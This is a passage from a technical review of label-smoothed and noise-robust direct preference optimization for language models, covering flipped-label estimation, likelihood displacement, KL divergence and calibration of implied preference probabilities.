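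Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, change the target gradually. Their method, POWER-DL, combines a different preference loss with "dynamic labels" that limit the damage when chance makes a good but rarely compared response look bad. Each label l starts at 1. After every update it moves a fraction γ of the way towards the value that would make the gradient zero. For a pair with one recorded label, that value is σ(m), so the rule is

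l ← (1 − γ)l + γσ(m).

The weight on the update is l − σ(m), as in cDPO with p̂ = l. The margin rises and the label falls until they meet. If the margin starts at zero and gains k times the weight at each small step, it stops where

m = (k/γ)(1 − σ(m)).

This gives a margin of 0.40 when k/γ is 1, 1.63 when it is 10 and 3.36 when it is 100. Since k is proportional to how often the dataset compares the two responses, rarely compared pairs stop at smaller margins. Rashidinejad and Tian prove a more general result, in which the trained model stays near the initial model on poorly covered pairs and approaches the preferences in the data on well-covered ones. In a language-model dataset where each pair appears once, all pairs have the same coverage, so any difference must come from similar pairs that share parameters.

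### Estimating whether a label is flipped

Four recent methods try to work out which labels are wrong. FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), by Xu and colleagues, and the expectation-maximization method in *RE-PO* both start from the flip mixture and its probability that a label is correct. For a pair with flip rate ε, the log-odds of that probability are

log(p̂/(1 − p̂)) = m + log((1 − ε)/ε).

Using this as the soft target puts the stopping margin a fixed distance from the current margin, set by ε. At ε = 0.1, the stopping margin is 2.20 higher than the current one. At ε = 0.5, the two are equal, and the model learns nothing from the pair. At ε = 0.8, the stopping margin is 1.39 lower, so training moves the model away from the labeled preference.

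The two methods differ in where ε comes from. Xu and colleagues predict it with a logistic regression on features of the pair: the lengths of the responses, their log-probabilities under the model, and their implied rewards. Each feature enters as an average over the two responses and as an absolute difference, so swapping the responses doesn't change the predicted ε. They fit the regression during a warm-up phase, then alternate between updating it and the policy. In one test with 20% of labels flipped, the model ranked 98.6% of clean test pairs correctly with the warm-up and 85.0% without it.

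The policy is guaranteed to converge to the clean optimum only if the flip model is accurate, and the guarantee for the flip model in turn requires an accurate policy. The simulated errors also suit the method because they came from the same kind of logistic model that it uses to predict flips. In the test with added flips, the regression used only length features, and its predicted flip probabilities still had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. Human mistakes may not depend on length so predictably.

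*RE-PO* instead estimates a separate error rate for each annotator. The expectation step computes p̂ for every label from the formula above. The maximization step trains on the cDPO loss with those targets and sets each annotator's reliability to the average p̂ of their labels. In practice, the method makes these updates batch by batch, using a moving average for the reliabilities. At the start of training, this is ordinary cDPO with the annotator's error rate as s.

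While the annotator's estimated error rate is below 50%, the formula doesn't reverse the direction of training on a wrong label, although *RE-PO* says that a target near zero later does so. The target for a firmly contradicted label is close to zero, but σ(m) is even closer, so the method nearly ignores the label without reversing it.

PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, can reverse a label. It subtracts the recent average margin from each margin m and divides by the recent standard deviation to get a standardized margin z. From z it computes three weights that add up to 1. The "clean" weight multiplies the DPO loss and grows with z. The "flip" weight multiplies the DPO loss on the reversed pair and grows as z falls. The "tie" weight multiplies a tie loss, log(1 + e^|m|), and is largest relative to the others when z is near zero.

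For positive margins the tie loss is identical to the reversed loss, and for negative margins it is identical to the ordinary DPO loss. The combined loss is therefore cDPO with a target that depends on the sign of the margin:

- If m is positive, p̂ is the clean weight.
- If m is negative, p̂ is 1 minus the flip weight.

With weights of 0.2 for clean, 0.2 for flip and 0.6 for tie, the target is 0.2 at positive margins and 0.8 at negative ones, so training pulls the pair's margin towards zero from both sides. This pull is much stronger than cDPO's at p̂ = 0.5. If a pair is certain to be a tie and its margin is 1, the gradient weight is −0.73, compared with −0.23 under cDPO. PLC-DPO and geometric averaging treat ties in opposite ways.

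Because PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin, it can count a pair as evidence of a flip even when the model's ranking matches the label. For example, if the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has z = −1.5. PLC-DPO limits the damage by starting with plain DPO and later mixing in the corrected loss only to the extent that one of the three weights dominates.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) also standardizes margins but keeps zero as the dividing line. The method gives every label full weight unless the model's margin contradicts it by more than a set amount. Beyond that point it reduces the label's weight, and if the contradiction is strong, it reverses the label completely.

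### Errors that confirm themselves

A method that uses the model being trained to estimate which labels are wrong can treat the model's errors as label errors. Suppose the starting model overrates long answers and has a margin of −3 on a pair whose label correctly favours the short one. At an assumed error rate of 10%, the flip mixture gives this label a weight of 0.26, compared with 0.95 under plain DPO, so training corrects the model's error more slowly. A method that reverses the label would reinforce the error. In *RE-PO*, low targets also reduce the annotator's estimated reliability, which lowers the targets on all of that person's labels. The theorem that RE-PO recovers true reliabilities assumes a perfectly calibrated model.

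The data can't always show which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues point out that reversing every label and also swapping trust with distrust for each one leaves the fit unchanged. The initial DPO run determines which of the two readings the method ends up with, and their consistency proof assumes that this run already points toward the correct one.

Even a perfect model can detect only some flips from single labels. If flipped and clean labels are equally common and the true margin is known, Luo and colleagues prove that the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is

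1/(1 + e^|m|).

The probability that an annotator sincerely prefers the response most people reject is 27% at a margin of 1, 10% at 2.20 and 0.7% at 5. Finding every flipped label in a dataset of n pairs takes margins of order log n, or about 11 for 60,000 pairs. When the margin is small, a single label isn't enough to tell whether the annotator made a mistake or held a minority view.

Cho and colleagues tested for self-confirmation by flipping 20% of labels and inspecting the weights. The average flip weight was 0.473 on the flipped pairs and 0.197 on the untouched pairs. There were four times as many untouched pairs, so they still received about 62% of the total flip weight, though some of their original labels may have been wrong. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen untouched one 73% of the time. Lengthening the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training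 barely changed that figure, which suggests that early mistakes weren't the main cause of the result.

They also compared the flip weights with an independent reward model's rankings on 8,000 held-out pairs. Pairs on which the reward model's ranking contradicted the label had the higher flip weight 78% of the time. This check can expose errors peculiar to the trained model, but not biases it shares with the reward model. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in the method itself, since the margin may be misleading when the policy and its reference make the same systematic errors.

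## Does capping the margin keep the policy close to its reference?

A cap on the reward margin limits how far the odds between the two responses in a pair can move from their value under the reference policy, but it doesn't determine how likely the model is to write either one. In practice both probabilities often fall together, and the margin can be exactly at the cap even after the model has moved most of its probability to responses outside the preference data.

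### One equation for two probabilities

Let a be the log-ratio of the preferred response, log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)], and b the log-ratio of the rejected one, so that g = a − b. The cDPO loss on a pair is lowest when

a − b = log((1 − s)/s)/β.

Under cDPO, β still affects the optimum, unlike under plain DPO with one-sided labels. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that with such labels the DPO minimizer ignores the reference policy, while the IPO minimizer still depends on it. The cDPO minimizer also depends on it, because its odds of the preferred response over the rejected one are the reference odds multiplied by ((1 − s)/s)^(1/β).

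The equation sets the difference between a and b but not their level. At s = 0.1 and β = 0.1 the difference is 22 nats, where a fall of 1 nat divides a probability by e, about 2.7. The loss is at its minimum if the preferred response keeps its original probability and the rejected one falls by 22 nats, but also if they fall by 30 and 52 nats. In the second case, the preferred response becomes ten trillion times less likely, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the data. Both responses can also rise, say by 25 and 3 nats, if they were unlikely enough to begin with, which is a problem when the rejected response is unsafe.

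*C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a family of losses that includes DPO, cDPO and IPO. Each loss places one constraint on two unknown probabilities, and both probabilities can go to zero without violating it. Raising β doesn't prevent this. As β grows, the target for a − b shrinks toward zero, but a − b is also zero when the log-probabilities of both responses have fallen by 30 nats.

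### Adding a third response

In the earlier example with only two possible responses, the cap determined the policy, because two probabilities that add up to 1 can be calculated from their ratio. With a third response, the ratio between the first two no longer determines their probabilities. Suppose the reference policy gives the two responses in the pair 0.495 each and a third response 0.01. With s = 0.1 and β = 1, the preferred response should end up nine times as likely as the rejected one.

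| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Third | cDPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0 |
| A | 0.891 | 0.099 | 0.01 | 0.325 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 1.80 |
| C | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.325 | 4.51 |

Policies A, B and C all reach the lowest possible loss, yet the KL divergence of C is more than twelve times that of A. As the pair's total probability goes to zero, the divergence approaches −log 0.01, or 4.6 nats. This limit depends only on the third response's reference probability, which is 0.01 here. A long text can easily have a reference probability of e^(−200), and a policy that put all its probability on that text would have a divergence of 200 nats.

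Policy C is also the exact RLHF solution for a reward function that rates the third response 8.6 above the preferred one. The data can't rule out this reward function because nobody compared the third response with anything. A single comparison between it and either of the others would set a second ratio and so fix all three probabilities. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a condition of this kind, a "connected comparison graph", to extend its results from pairs to the whole policy. A dataset with one pair per prompt leaves almost every possible response unconnected. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) cites work by Song and colleagues showing that DPO's performance guarantee can fail when the data cover only part of the response space.

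### Why both probabilities often fall

The loss permits both probabilities to fall, but it doesn't by itself explain why they so often do. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace the effect to "gradient entanglement". Each update pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, but both depend on the same parameters, so each push moves both responses. Let u and v be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step then changes them by approximately

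Δ log π(y_w|x) = C(‖u‖² − u·v)

Δ log π(y_l|x) = C(u·v − ‖v‖²),

where C is the learning rate times β times the weight on the pair. The difference between the two lines is C‖u − v‖², so the gap widens whenever C is positive. But the preferred response becomes less likely if u·v is larger than ‖u‖², and the rejected one becomes more likely if u·v is larger than ‖v‖². Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which makes a joint fall more common than a joint rise.

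The table shows three cases with ‖u‖² = 4 and ‖v‖² = 9. The last column applies if the gradients keep these proportions until the gap has widened by 22 nats.

| u·v | Preferred, per step (C = 1) | Rejected, per step (C = 1) | Preferred, at a gap of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | −7 | +4.9 |
| 5 | −1 | −4 | −7.3 |
| 5.83 | −1.83 | −3.17 | −30 |

The last row reproduces the earlier case in which the responses' log-probabilities fall by 30 and 52 nats. This requires a cosine similarity of 0.97 between the two gradients.

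cDPO and DPO differ only in C, the weight on the update, so label smoothing scales the changes in both log-probabilities by the same factor. Below the stopping margin, it therefore can't turn a fall in the preferred response's probability into a rise. At the stopping margin C is zero, which ends the fall, and beyond it C is negative, so a pair whose probabilities were falling together starts to recover. Under plain DPO, the fall continues for as long as the gap widens and the gradients stay alike. The cap thus gives some indirect protection, but how far the probabilities fall before the stopping margin depends on the gradients, which the trainer doesn't set.

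Similar responses tend to have similar gradients. In a simplified model with two responses that differ in one word, Yuan and colleagues show that DPO makes the differing word in the preferred response more likely and the shared words after it less likely. A longer shared ending lowers the probability of the whole response further. They tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred answer became more likely when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative". It became less likely when both answers continued with the same words, and its probability fell further with a longer ending. The theory doesn't fully explain this drop, because the gradients measured in the tests with shared endings met its condition for the preferred answer to become more likely. Yuan and colleagues suspect that their small-step approximation is too loose.

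*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also links the effect, which it calls likelihood displacement, to pairs of similar responses. These include many of the pairs for which a trainer would want a soft target, such as two drafts that differ by a few words.

Asadi and colleagues offer a different explanation. The KL penalty in RLHF is a sum over all possible responses of π log(π/π_ref). They keep only the terms for responses in the dataset and show that the resulting problem leads to the same DPO loss. Unlike the full sum, the shortened one can be negative, because each term is negative when π is below π_ref and lowest when π is π_ref/e. Making the dataset's responses less likely can therefore improve the objective. At its optimum, a dataset response has at most 37% of its reference probability unless its reward is higher than that of every response outside the dataset.

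This suggests, but doesn't prove, that DPO must lower both probabilities. Ordinary RLHF has no such incentive but leads to the same loss, so the loss alone gives no reason to expect one problem's solution over the other's. Asadi and colleagues write only that the result "hints at" the underlying reason.

### How far the probabilities fall

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports figures from a long run of plain DPO that trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table shows the average change in log-probability since the first pass through the data.

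| Pass | Preferred | Rejected | Widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −33.3 | −75.6 | 42.3 |
| 1,000 | −61.1 | −178.0 | 116.9 |

The preferred response's log-probability fell by 33 nats as the gap widened by its first 42 nats, then by only 28 more as the gap widened by another 75. A cap would mainly have prevented the later widening, when the preferred response fell less for each nat of widening. If the early fall was steady, the preferred response would already have fallen about 17 nats by the time the gap had widened by 22, making it tens of millions of times less likely than at the start. This is a rough estimate for a run that did not use smoothing and made unusually many passes over unusually few pairs.

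In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, Furuta and colleagues compared DPO, cDPO and geometric DPO. They tracked the log-ratios of both responses and the reward gap on Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday plans, and on Anthropic's harmlessness data. DPO lowered both log-ratios sharply and widened the reward gap more than cDPO or geometric DPO did. cDPO lowered the log-ratios less than DPO did. The methods ranked in the same order on both datasets, even though the datasets' soft labels are distributed differently.

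These curves fit the entanglement account, in which a smaller gap means a smaller joint fall. The cDPO runs used a separate soft label for each pair, so they don't test a single smoothing rate. Many of the labels were well below 0.9, so their target gaps were smaller than s = 0.1 would give at the same β.

Yuan and colleagues recorded similar curves when they trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B with IPO on Reddit summaries. The log-probabilities of both responses fell even though IPO's target is finite. But these runs used the version of IPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens, so the cap on the total gap was far looser than the formula suggests.

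### Penalties that set the level

Researchers who want to control the level of the probabilities add a term that the margin doesn't contain. The C2-DPO method of Asadi and colleagues adds

λ(a + b)²

to the DPO loss. They note that the same term could go into any loss in the family. With cDPO, a − b = 22 and a + b = 0 together would give a = 11 and b = −11. The preferred response would become about 60,000 times more likely, and the rejected one less likely by the same factor.

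In their experiments λ was only 0.0002, but the penalty grows with the square of the sum. The penalty is 0.10 if only the rejected response's log-probability falls, by 22 nats, and 1.34 if the chosen response's falls by 30 nats and the rejected response's by 52. For comparison, the DPO loss starts at 0.69.

The constraint a + b = 0 can't always be met exactly. In the three-response example, it would require the preferred response to have a probability of 1.485. Asadi and colleagues also propose keeping the sum of the two probabilities at its reference value, which selects policy A in that example. They trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 pairs, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the responses to 200 held-out prompts. All four versions of their penalty beat plain DPO, and the versions based on a + b did best.

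Other methods act on the preferred response alone. DPOP, by Pal and colleagues, applies a penalty only when that response is less likely than under the reference policy. Yuan and colleagues tested DPOP and three other losses that explicitly reward a higher probability for the preferred response, and all four raised it. SPPO sets a separate target for each response instead of one target for the difference between them. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, it raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one.

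Yuan and colleagues also suggest changing the update instead of the loss, by dividing each response's gradient by its norm. The log-probability of the preferred response then changes in proportion to ‖u‖(1 − cos θ) and that of the rejected response in proportion to −‖v‖(1 − cos θ), where u and v are their respective gradients and θ is the angle between them. To first order, the preferred response can't become less likely and the rejected one can't become more likely, however similar the two responses are. Their other proposal is to apply the loss only to the words that distinguish the two responses.

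### KL divergence from the reference

Tang and colleagues compare the KL penalty in RLHF with the regularization in DPO and related losses. Near the start of training, when the smooth losses all resemble a squared loss, this regularization acts as a penalty on g²/2, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The gradient of the KL divergence has the same form as the gradient of this penalty, up to a constant factor, but uses responses sampled from the current policy instead of the dataset. For policies A, B and C above, g²/2 on the dataset's pair is 2.41 in all three cases, while the KL divergence ranges from 0.36 to 4.51.

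They then measured both quantities while using the IPO loss to train models to summarize text, at values of β from 0.001 to 100. The two rose and fell together when β was large, but the relation was much looser when β was small and the gaps grew quickly. Even where the relation held, the KL divergence ranged from roughly 0.3 to 32 and the penalty from 0.03 to 3.2. Both varied about a hundredfold, so Tang and colleagues' description of the variation in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic is true only of its absolute size.

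They also compared IPO with DPO and four other losses. At small β, the six losses differed little in KL from the reference. At large β, IPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO, and the hinge loss fell in between. One would expect this if the cap matters only when training can reach it. In their version of IPO, the target gap is 1/β, so at β = 0.001 it is 1,000 nats. At a given KL, all six losses produced summaries of similar quality, which suggests that a trainer could replace one loss with another by adjusting β and the length of the run.

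Changing β also affects plain DPO in practice, even though the optimum doesn't depend on β when labels are one-sided. Asadi and colleagues sampled 32 responses per test prompt from Zephyr-7B models trained with DPO, and the estimated KL divergence was smaller at larger β. They suggest that training does little to push probability towards responses very unlike those in the data. Hu and colleagues point to early stopping, weight decay and the limits of the network, which keep real training runs from reaching the optimum. These constraints also weaken DPO's link to RLHF. In a small simulation by Hu and colleagues, the two methods produced almost identical policies without weight decay, but the policies differed more as weight decay increased.

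Measurements of KL divergence under cDPO itself appear to be scarce. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Asadi and colleagues report any. The curves of Furuta and colleagues cover only the responses in their data, so they can't show which other responses gained the probability that these lost. Because the average margin doesn't reveal the KL divergence, a trainer who needs the policy to stay close to its reference should measure the divergence on sampled responses, as Asadi and colleagues did.

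### One cap for every pair

With a single smoothing rate, cDPO moves even the pairs that the reference policy already handles well towards the common stopping gap. Hu and colleagues study losses that depend only on the gap and have a single minimum, a class that includes cDPO, DPO and IPO. They prove that, under mild conditions, if the reference policy is ideal on some prompts and poor on others, a policy that minimizes such a loss and improves on the poor prompts must get worse on the ideal ones.

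On other pairs, the cap can hold the policy too close to a bad reference. Yang and colleagues point out that DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference, so a model can lower its loss while still giving the rejected response a higher probability. Suppose the reference makes the rejected response 40 nats more likely than the preferred one. With a stopping gap of 22, cDPO leaves it 18 nats more likely however long training continues. Plain DPO would eventually reverse the order, although its gradient weight has dropped to 0.018 by the time the gap reaches 40. cDPO would need s below 0.018 to reverse it.

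Whether this is a fault depends on the aim. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF can produce the same ranking by correctly balancing reward against closeness to the reference. Differences of this size can also come from length alone, since longer responses usually have a lower total probability.

The stopping gap is optimal only for the training pairs. On new prompts, or new responses to familiar prompts, the gap depends on how the network generalizes, and it can be larger, smaller or reversed. Furuta and colleagues found that a fitted ranking can transfer poorly. Their DPO model agreed with the judge's label on 94.0% of test pairs when the plans were written by people and PaLM 2-L, as in training, but on only 61.6% when GPT-4's plans replaced the human ones. cDPO had the best average accuracy of the three methods, but this is an empirical result that doesn't follow from the cap.

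### When a fall does no harm

Furuta and colleagues don't regard a falling probability for the preferred response as a failure in itself. They argue that open-ended tasks such as conversation have many good answers, and a model may have to make both recorded responses less likely to find better ones. They contrast this with mathematics and programming, where the preferred response may be one of few correct solutions. Their results are at least consistent with this view, since DPO lowered both log-ratios more than cDPO did and still won more comparisons on the planning data.

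Yuan and colleagues make a similar distinction based on where the preferred responses come from. If they come from a model still in training, it isn't clear that their probability should rise. But if a much stronger model wrote them, or a person wrote them as demonstrations, they are what the trained model should learn to produce, and a fall in their probability defeats the purpose.

The harm also depends on which responses gain the lost probability, and the cap does not influence this. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that when Pythia-410M was trained on Anthropic's data, probability became concentrated on outputs the model was already confident in, while the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell. Asadi and colleagues say it is still unclear what kinds of responses become more likely.

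## Does smoothing make the implied preference probabilities better calibrated?

Several methods for detecting flipped labels use the trained model's σ(m) as evidence, so σ(m) must be accurate as a probability, not just as a ranking of the responses. Smoothing changes σ(m) directly, but whether it moves σ(m) closer to the true preference probability depends largely on whether the model memorizes its training pairs or learns from many similar pairs at once.

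### What σ(m) should match

A formal definition of calibration for predicted rankings comes from Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. For two responses it reduces to

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | σ(m) = p) = p for every p.

If a model is calibrated, y₁ wins 70% of the pairs on which the model gives it a 70% chance of winning. This only constrains the average over those pairs, so the model can be calibrated and still be wrong about each one. For example, y₁'s true chance of winning could be 90% on half of them and 50% on the other half.

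The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins, takes the difference between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by bin size. Preference datasets list the preferred response first, so if pairs are scored in that order, every comparison is a win and only a model that is certain of every label gets an error of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for evaluating reward models, avoids this by scoring each pair in both orders, with opposite outcomes. A model that always predicts 0.5 then has an ECE of zero, so ECE needs to be read alongside accuracy.

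The result also depends on which labels are used as outcomes. Held-out data from a noisy dataset has the same kinds of label errors as the training data, so it tests whether σ(m) matches the observed preference q, not the true preference η. With majority labels, a model that correctly gives y₁ a probability of 0.9 looks underconfident, because the majority label is always y₁ when nine in ten judges prefer it.

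Many papers also use "calibration" to describe the confidence of a model's factual answers, which is a separate question. It concerns π(y|x), the probability of producing an answer, and how often answers with a given probability are correct. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO leaves these output probabilities overconfident because its loss fits preferences between responses instead. Smoothing doesn't directly control them either. Since σ(m) depends only on a ratio measured against the reference policy, a model can give a correct answer a 90% chance of beating a wrong one whether it produces the correct answer 99% of the time or almost never.

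### Two errors in opposite directions

In the earlier example, where the true preference is 0.90 and the flip rate is 20%, smoothing adds to the model's underconfidence. If the model pools enough similar pairs to learn their average, it gives y₁ a probability of 0.74 under plain DPO and 0.64 under cDPO with s = 0.2.

Now suppose the model memorizes a single label for each pair. DPO pushes the probability of the recorded preference towards 1, but a second label from the same noisy source would agree with the first only 62% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²), and a clean label would agree 69% of the time (0.74 × 0.90 + 0.26 × 0.10). Smoothing helps here by holding the probability at 0.80.

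| | Pooled pairs: probability of y₁ | Memorized labels: probability of the recorded preference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with new noisy labels | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Agreement with clean labels | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| DPO | 0.74 | approaches 1 |
| cDPO, s = 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| rDPO, s = 0.2 | 0.90 | approaches 1 |

Against clean labels, cDPO raises the calibration error from 16 to 26 percentage points in the pooled case but lowers it from 31 to 11 in the memorized case. Against noisy labels, plain DPO is perfectly calibrated in the pooled case and rDPO is overconfident. A trainer who checks calibration on held-out noisy data would therefore reject rDPO, even though it recovers the true preference.

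The memorizing model would need s = 0.31 to match clean labels. This is well above the flip rate because an unflipped label can still record a minority view. Even then, the model would give every recorded label 69%, flipped or not, so it would be calibrated on its training pairs, but its probabilities would not help identify which labels to doubt.

Fine-tuning a language model falls somewhere between the two cases. More passes over the data, or fewer pairs that resemble each other, should move it towards memorization and make smoothing more useful.

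### What carries over from classifiers

In 2019, Müller and colleagues studied how label smoothing affects calibration in image classifiers and a translation model. Networks trained on hard labels were overconfident on new examples. Label smoothing reduced their calibration error about as well as temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained network's scores by one number chosen on held-out data. But smoothing also drew the examples of each class into tight clusters, which discarded information about which other classes an example resembled. As a result, smaller networks trained to imitate a smoothed network's outputs did worse than those trained to imitate a network that had learned from hard labels.

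Label smoothing's calibration benefit carries over to preference pairs to the extent that DPO overfits as those classifiers did. The classification experiments used standard benchmarks, where most labels are right and most examples have one correct class, so a well-trained classifier should be confident. Preferences often have a true probability well away from 0 and 1, and flipped labels already pull the observed frequencies towards one half. Smoothing can also remove what a classifier learns about how wrong answers resemble one another. This can't happen with only two classes, but cDPO has a similar drawback because it draws the margins of close calls and clear preferences towards the same value.

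In DPO, temperature scaling is equivalent to multiplying every margin by a constant after training. This changes the implied probabilities but not the policy or the ranking of any pair. In the pooled example, a factor of 3.7 brings cDPO's implied probability from 0.64 back to 0.90. As with lowering β, no single factor suits every pair, but the error is small here, since a pair with a true preference of 0.60 ends up at 0.63. Choosing the factor requires some clean labels.

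### A simulation with known preferences

In their October 2026 paper on reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), Luo and colleagues used synthetic data, with no language model, to test how well different losses recover a known preference. Each comparison had 10 or 50 numerical features, and its true margin was a weighted sum of them. The researchers drew clean labels from the Bradley–Terry model, reversed up to 40% of the labels, and used each method to estimate the weights from 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons. In this setting, DPO is ordinary logistic regression.

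The angle between the estimated and true weight vectors measures error in direction, which determines how a method ranks pairs. The relative error, which is the length of the difference between the two vectors divided by the length of the true one, also includes error in scale. If the direction were exact, a relative error of 0.56 from shrinkage would mean margins at 44% of their proper size. The table gives the relative error under random flips, averaged over 12 settings with 100 repetitions each. For methods that needed tuning, the tuned value, such as an assumed rate, was chosen using clean validation labels.

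| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.162 | 0.364 | 0.563 | 0.728 | 0.872 |
| cDPO | 0.239 | 0.443 | 0.612 | 0.756 | 0.884 |
| rDPO | 0.445 | 0.219 | 0.303 | 0.436 | 0.667 |
| Flip mixture | 0.311 | 0.212 | 0.289 | 0.404 | 0.634 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.300 | 0.424 | 0.630 |
| RW-DPO | 0.178 | 0.227 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.612 |

cDPO did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, as the pooled case predicts. rDPO and the flip mixture did much better than DPO once there were flips to correct.

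Almost all of that improvement was in scale. Averaged over the four positive flip rates, the angle was about 22 degrees for every method, while the relative error ranged from 0.381 for RW-DPO to 0.674 for cDPO. Luo and colleagues explain this with a classical result about regression on Gaussian features. If flips are independent of the features, the chance of each label depends only on the true margin. Suppose the best fit had a component perpendicular to the true direction. Reversing that component would give the same average loss, because Gaussian features with equal variances are symmetric. DPO's loss is convex, so the midpoint of the two fits, which has no such component, does at least as well. Random flips therefore change the length of the weights but do not bias their direction. The same is true for cDPO and rDPO, whose losses are also convex. A finite sample still gives a noisy direction,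 and the flips add to that noise. The angle was about 9 degrees for a fit to the clean labels.

The protection disappears when label flips depend on the features and the features are skewed. Luo and colleagues tied the flips to a feature direction unrelated to the true preference, as if annotators shared an irrelevant bias. At a flip rate of 20%, DPO's direction was off by 0.424 radians (24 degrees). cDPO had the same angular error and a larger relative error (0.645 against DPO's 0.602). RW-DPO reduced the angle to 0.376 radians. At 40%, no method recovered the direction.

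The column without flips shows the effect of assuming label errors that aren't there. RW-DPO stayed close to DPO, at 0.178, because it leaves a label at full weight unless the model's prediction contradicts it clearly enough. The methods with an assumed error rate did worse. Their tuning evidently included only positive rates, since at zero they all become plain DPO. If the true preference is 0.80 and all labels are clean, assuming a 10% error rate makes cDPO underconfident, with an implied probability of 0.74, and makes rDPO and the flip mixture overconfident, at 0.875.

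Luo and colleagues measure calibration directly with log-loss on 5,000 clean test comparisons, which is the average of −log σ(m) with m taken in the direction of each clean label. For a true preference of 0.90, the lowest possible average is 0.325. DPO's 0.74 in the pooled example would raise it to 0.406, and cDPO's 0.64 would raise it to 0.499. Log-loss is also lower when a model distinguishes clear preferences from close ones, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. But when all methods have nearly the same direction, most of the difference between them must come from scale. Under random flips, RW-DPO had the lowest average, 0.545, and the flip mixture had 0.546. The paper gives no log-loss for DPO or cDPO and no breakdown by flip rate, so the evidence about those two methods' calibration is the relative error.

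The simulation is good evidence that smoothing worsens underconfidence when a model pools its data, but it could hardly have shown how smoothing helps a model that overfits. Even the smallest dataset had about 30 training comparisons per weight, which left the model little capacity to memorize individual labels.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* tested how often language models agreed with an AI judge on pairs of everyday plans. DPO's agreement fell from 94.0% on familiar pairs to 61.6% on pairs with GPT-4's plans and 66.3% on pairs with GPT-3.5's, while cDPO, which smooths the labels, had the best average. But a pair counted as correct whenever σ(m) gave the judge's choice more than 50%, so this result doesn't show whether smoothing made the probabilities better calibrated.

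These percentages measure accuracy, not calibration, because doubling every margin would leave them unchanged while making the implied probabilities far more extreme. The drop in DPO's accuracy does suggest a risk of serious overconfidence. If its average confidence stayed near 94% on the GPT-4 pairs, it would overstate its accuracy by about 32 points. But Furuta and colleagues don't report that confidence. They could have compared σ(m) directly with the judge's soft label for each pair, but they reduced both to a choice of winner.

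The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, because cDPO was trained with separate soft labels that indicated which pairs were close calls, while DPO was trained only on which response the judge favoured. That extra information could account for cDPO's better accuracy on unfamiliar pairs.

### What researchers have measured

Calibrated DPO addresses the scale of implied rewards rather than the calibration of preference probabilities. *Cal-DPO* defines an implied reward as calibrated when it has the same scale as the true reward, so that log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = r(x,y)/β for each response, and distinguishes this from the calibration of confidence. Because true rewards are rarely available, the method sets the reward to 1/2 for every preferred response and −1/2 for every rejected one. It adds squared penalties to a DPO term without β, which pull the two log-ratios towards 1/(2β)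 and −1/(2β).

These targets set the level of both responses' probabilities, which the ordinary margin cap does not. In training runs on UltraFeedback, the preferred responses became more likely than under the reference policy, whereas DPO made them less likely. The model also scored higher than DPO on all seven reasoning benchmarks, including 34.9% against 21.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As probabilities, however, the targets are no better informed than cDPO's, because they give every pair a reward margin of 1 and an implied preference probability of 0.73, the same as cDPO with s = 0.27. The paper's own formula for the preference probability omits β, so at β = 0.1 it would give 0.99995 for the same targets. The experiments compare benchmark scores and win rates but don't test whether predicted preferences match observed ones.

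Two studies have measured calibration in separate reward models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 baseline on RewardBench, a test set for reward models. Two versions of the paper's own trained reward model had errors of 10.6% and 5.2%, and both were more accurate than the baseline. On a successor to RewardBench, Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate, though the relation was imperfect and was weakest for mathematics and precise instruction-following. Neither study tests label smoothing, and the models they evaluate produce explicit scores, so the results can't be applied to the margin that DPO derives from a policy's log-probabilities.

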